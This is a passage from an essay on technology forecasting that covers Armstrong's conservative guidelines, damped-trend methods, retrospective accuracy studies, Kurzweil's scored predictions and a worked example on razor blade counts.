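Armstrong recommends basing margins of error on how wrong earlier forecasts were instead of how well the curve fits past data. In a study of telephone sales in Michigan, researchers calculated ranges that should have contained 95 per cent of the actual values. Ranges based on the fit to past data contained only 81 per cent, while those based on the errors of earlier forecasts contained 95 per cent.

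Armstrong also wants forecasters to compare a trend with what they know about its causes. In one test of 4,062 forecasts, the statistical trend ran opposite to what experts expected in about a sixth of cases. In 81 per cent of those cases, the actual value differed from the forecast in the direction the experts had expected. His main example is petrol prices, which rose steeply up to 1981 and would have kept rising under a simple extrapolation. Armstrong attributed the rise to collusion among oil producers, which he expected to collapse, so he drew a line back to the long-run trend over six years. The line fits the prices up to 1997 well. The economist Julian Simon did predict in 1981 that resource prices would fall, but Armstrong published the six-year line in 1992, when most of the fall was over.

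Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, expanded the list to 28 guidelines under the heading "be conservative". They found 105 papers with relevant comparisons, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. However, seven of the guidelines have no evidence, and several others have only one study each.

When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, Armstrong and colleagues advise shrinking the trend or averaging it with the trends of similar products. This is one of the thinly supported guidelines, since their evidence is a single study of new medicines, in which averaging reduced the error in first-year sales forecasts by 43 per cent. Mark Twain illustrated the danger of extending a trend too far. The lower Mississippi had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years, so he calculated that in another 742 years it would be less than two miles long. Twain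 extended a linear trend, so avoiding exponentials does not prevent absurd forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues use "conservative" to mean consistent with everything known about the situation, which can require forecasting a large change. For example, they wrote in 2015 that assuming Moore's law would weaken would not be conservative without strong evidence of a change in its causes. That was reasonable for computing per dollar. But the price of computer memory had already been falling for five years at less than half its old rate, so forecasters needed to check the exemption for Moore's law separately for each product.

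### Damped trends

A forecaster who only half believes in a trend can damp it, which means forecasting a smaller gain each year than the year before. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added damping to a standard method that estimates a series' current level L and its current yearly gain b. Their forecast for h years ahead is

L + b(q + q² + … + q^h)

When the damping factor q is 1, the forecast is a straight line, and when q is 0, the forecast stays flat. When q is between 0 and 1, the gains shrink by the same percentage every year and the forecast levels off at L + bq/(1 − q). When q is above 1, the gains grow exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie call "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

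To damp an exponential trend, the forecaster applies the formula to the logarithm of the quantity. Here is the result for a technology that has been doubling every two years:

| Damping factor | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | none |
| 0.98 | 22-fold | 280-fold | 24 million-fold |
| 0.9 | 7.6-fold | 15-fold | 23-fold |

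Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on data from the M-competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. The researchers fitted each method to all but the last part of each series, then compared its forecasts with that last part. The average error was 16.2 per cent with damping and 18.1 per cent with a straight-line trend. The errors were almost equal one step ahead, but for monthly series 18 months ahead they were 21.7 per cent with damping and 24.8 per cent with a straight-line trend.

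Later work mostly supported this. Armstrong and colleagues found eight papers that measured the effect of damping on unstable series. On average, damping reduced error by 12 per cent. Gardner concluded in the review *Exponential smoothing* (2006) that applying a damped trend to every series was still hard to beat.

These results apply only partly to technology. Technology costs are usually yearly figures, but the gains in the M-competition came from monthly and quarterly series, whose trends were more erratic. In a sample of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of the yearly ones, and their forecasts were no more accurate than before. The yearly forecasts also extended only six years ahead. Forecasts from a rival system that damped every series fell well below the actual values when the trend was strong, as it is for most information technologies.

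The yearly series in a later competition, which had 3,003 series in all, looked more favourable to damping. According to figures in Gardner and McKenzie (2009), *Why the damped trend works*, the procedure selected some damping for 57 to 71 per cent of the yearly series, depending on how it set the starting values. But these percentages measure how often damping fitted the past best, not how much it improved the forecasts.

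Kurzweil's 2005 doubling time of one year allows a rough test over a longer period. Extended for eighteen years without damping, it overestimates the rise in computing per dollar by a factor of 23. With q at 0.9, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 56. With q at 0.97, it would have been almost exactly right, though nobody could have known that in 2005. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be too optimistic, another hint that very light damping suits technology.

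### Checking published forecasts

Researchers have also gone back to forecasts that people actually published and checked whether they came true.

Carie Mullins prepared the largest of these studies for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including the kind of technology and the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from numerical trends were more accurate than opinions, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

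Fye and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late.

Two other studies examined longer-range forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed predictions made in 1967 for 2000. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of whether the technologies existed. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy at 76 per cent or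 better, depending on the definition.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast horizon, early or late | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| Albright | Computers and communication, 33 years ahead | Judged correct | about 80% |
| Albright | All other fields, 33 years ahead | Judged correct | under about 50% |
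| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, 20–30 years ahead | Available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% or better |

The gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes largely from the scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts by 2020, and the first one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success, because the robot existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because it arrived 15 years early and their rule allows only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". Their result is encouraging for an army deciding what to prepare for, but it gives little indication of how accurately the forecasts predicted dates.

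Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is sceptical of all these studies, with good reason. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and the studies rarely compared the forecasts with those from a simple method. Mullins and Fye did compare their forecasts with random guesses, but Open Philanthropy found those comparisons unconvincing.

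Another weakness of the preference for trends over opinion is that the methods were not assigned at random. Forecasters use numerical trends when they have a long, clean data series, and the technologies that produce such series may be easier to predict by any method.

All these studies found that forecasts about computing or information were more accurate than other forecasts. Albright attributes this to trends in computing that were already visible in 1967 and then continued. The small date error for transistors in the hindcasts is consistent with these findings. Together, the results are good support for the practical half of Kurzweil's claim, that information technologies are easier to forecast, whatever the reason for their growth.

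### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil made 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999. He later scored them himself, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports:

| Kurzweil's verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 89 |
| Essentially correct, due within a few years | 13 |
| Partially correct | 3 |
| About ten years off | 2 |
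| Just wrong | 1 |

That makes 82 per cent entirely correct, or 94 per cent with the second group included. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American who wrote the article, thinks the scoring is far too generous. The predictions he discusses are either about computers themselves or about what people would do with them.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that portable computers would get much lighter and thinner and come in many shapes. He also said that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and later defended this by saying that many or most chips already used vertical stacking. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to reach about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest only in 2015.

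The predictions about how people would use technology did worse. People did not typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and students did not work mainly by voice and stylus with software doing the teaching. Phone apps that translated speech appeared only at the end of 2009, yet Kurzweil counted translation as "commonly used". He also counted displays built into glasses as a success because some existed, arguing that he had never said they would be common. Rennie couldn't tell how Kurzweil had scored self-driving cars, because Kurzweil had not yet published the full list.

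Rennie's best objection concerns Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If this meant that people would carry small devices instead of using desktop machines, it can't count as a successful forecast, because many in Kurzweil's audience already had such devices in their pockets. Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's 1990 forecast that people would use networks for everyday tasks, since the French already had nearly three million terminals for that purpose in 1987.

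Kurzweil objected to an earlier critic who had picked out seven failures from his 108 predictions. He was right that seven selected failures do not measure accuracy. His own scoring is not a reliable measure either, because he made the predictions and decides what they meant.

His numerical forecasts leave less room for argument. In 2001 he projected that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. At HumanProgress's late-2017 price of about 3 cents a gigaflop, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³. The remaining 600-fold rise takes a little over nine doublings, or about twelve years at Kurzweil's current pace of sixteen months. That puts the date at around 2030, seven years late, because growth did not keep speeding up as he had assumed. (Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use would bring the date forward by several years.)

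### The rules applied to the razors

In March 2006, a forecaster with The Economist's chart and these rules would have reached the following answers:

| Rule | Evidence for the rule | Would it have ruled out the razor forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend only straight lines on a log plot | Argued, with some support from hindcasts | Yes, because the growth rate rose from 1.0 to 7.7 per cent a year |
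| Check that further methods exist and will not saturate | Argued only | Probably, because each blade added weight and size |
| Use at least five observations | Mostly received wisdom | No, there were exactly five |
| Do not extend an acceleration | Eight studies, with one in favour of acceleration | Yes for the hyperbola, no for the power law |
| Be wary of forecasting further ahead than the data go back | One study of medicines | No, because the data covered 103 years |
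| Damp the trend | Tests on thousands of series, mostly from business | It would have allowed a few more blades |
| Trust short-range forecasts more | Over a thousand published forecasts | No, because the hyperbola's date was only years away |

Damping gives sensible forecasts of blade counts, but they depend on the damping factor, q. The Fusion had one more blade than the Quattro, released three years earlier, so the trend starts at a third of a blade a year. With q at 0.9, the forecast is 6.8 blades in 2015, the year Dorco released its seven-bladed razor, and never more than eight. With q at 0.5, the forecast never exceeds 5.3, which is closer to what Gillette did. Five unevenly spaced razors are too little data to choose between these values.

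The Gillette vice-president was more accurate than the curves, so following Mullins's preference for trends over opinion would have produced a worse forecast here. The vice-president knew what the company was developing, and his accuracy fits the finding that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen.

The rule against extending an acceleration has been tested more directly than the other rules that exclude the hyperbola, but it can make forecasts too low. A forecaster who extended METR's long-run doubling time of seven months from February 2025 would have expected the best AI models to have a time horizon of a little over three hours a year later, but the actual figure was 12 hours. Armstrong allows an exception for short-range forecasts when the data are good and the cause of the acceleration is known, but he doubts that forecasters would recognise such a case.
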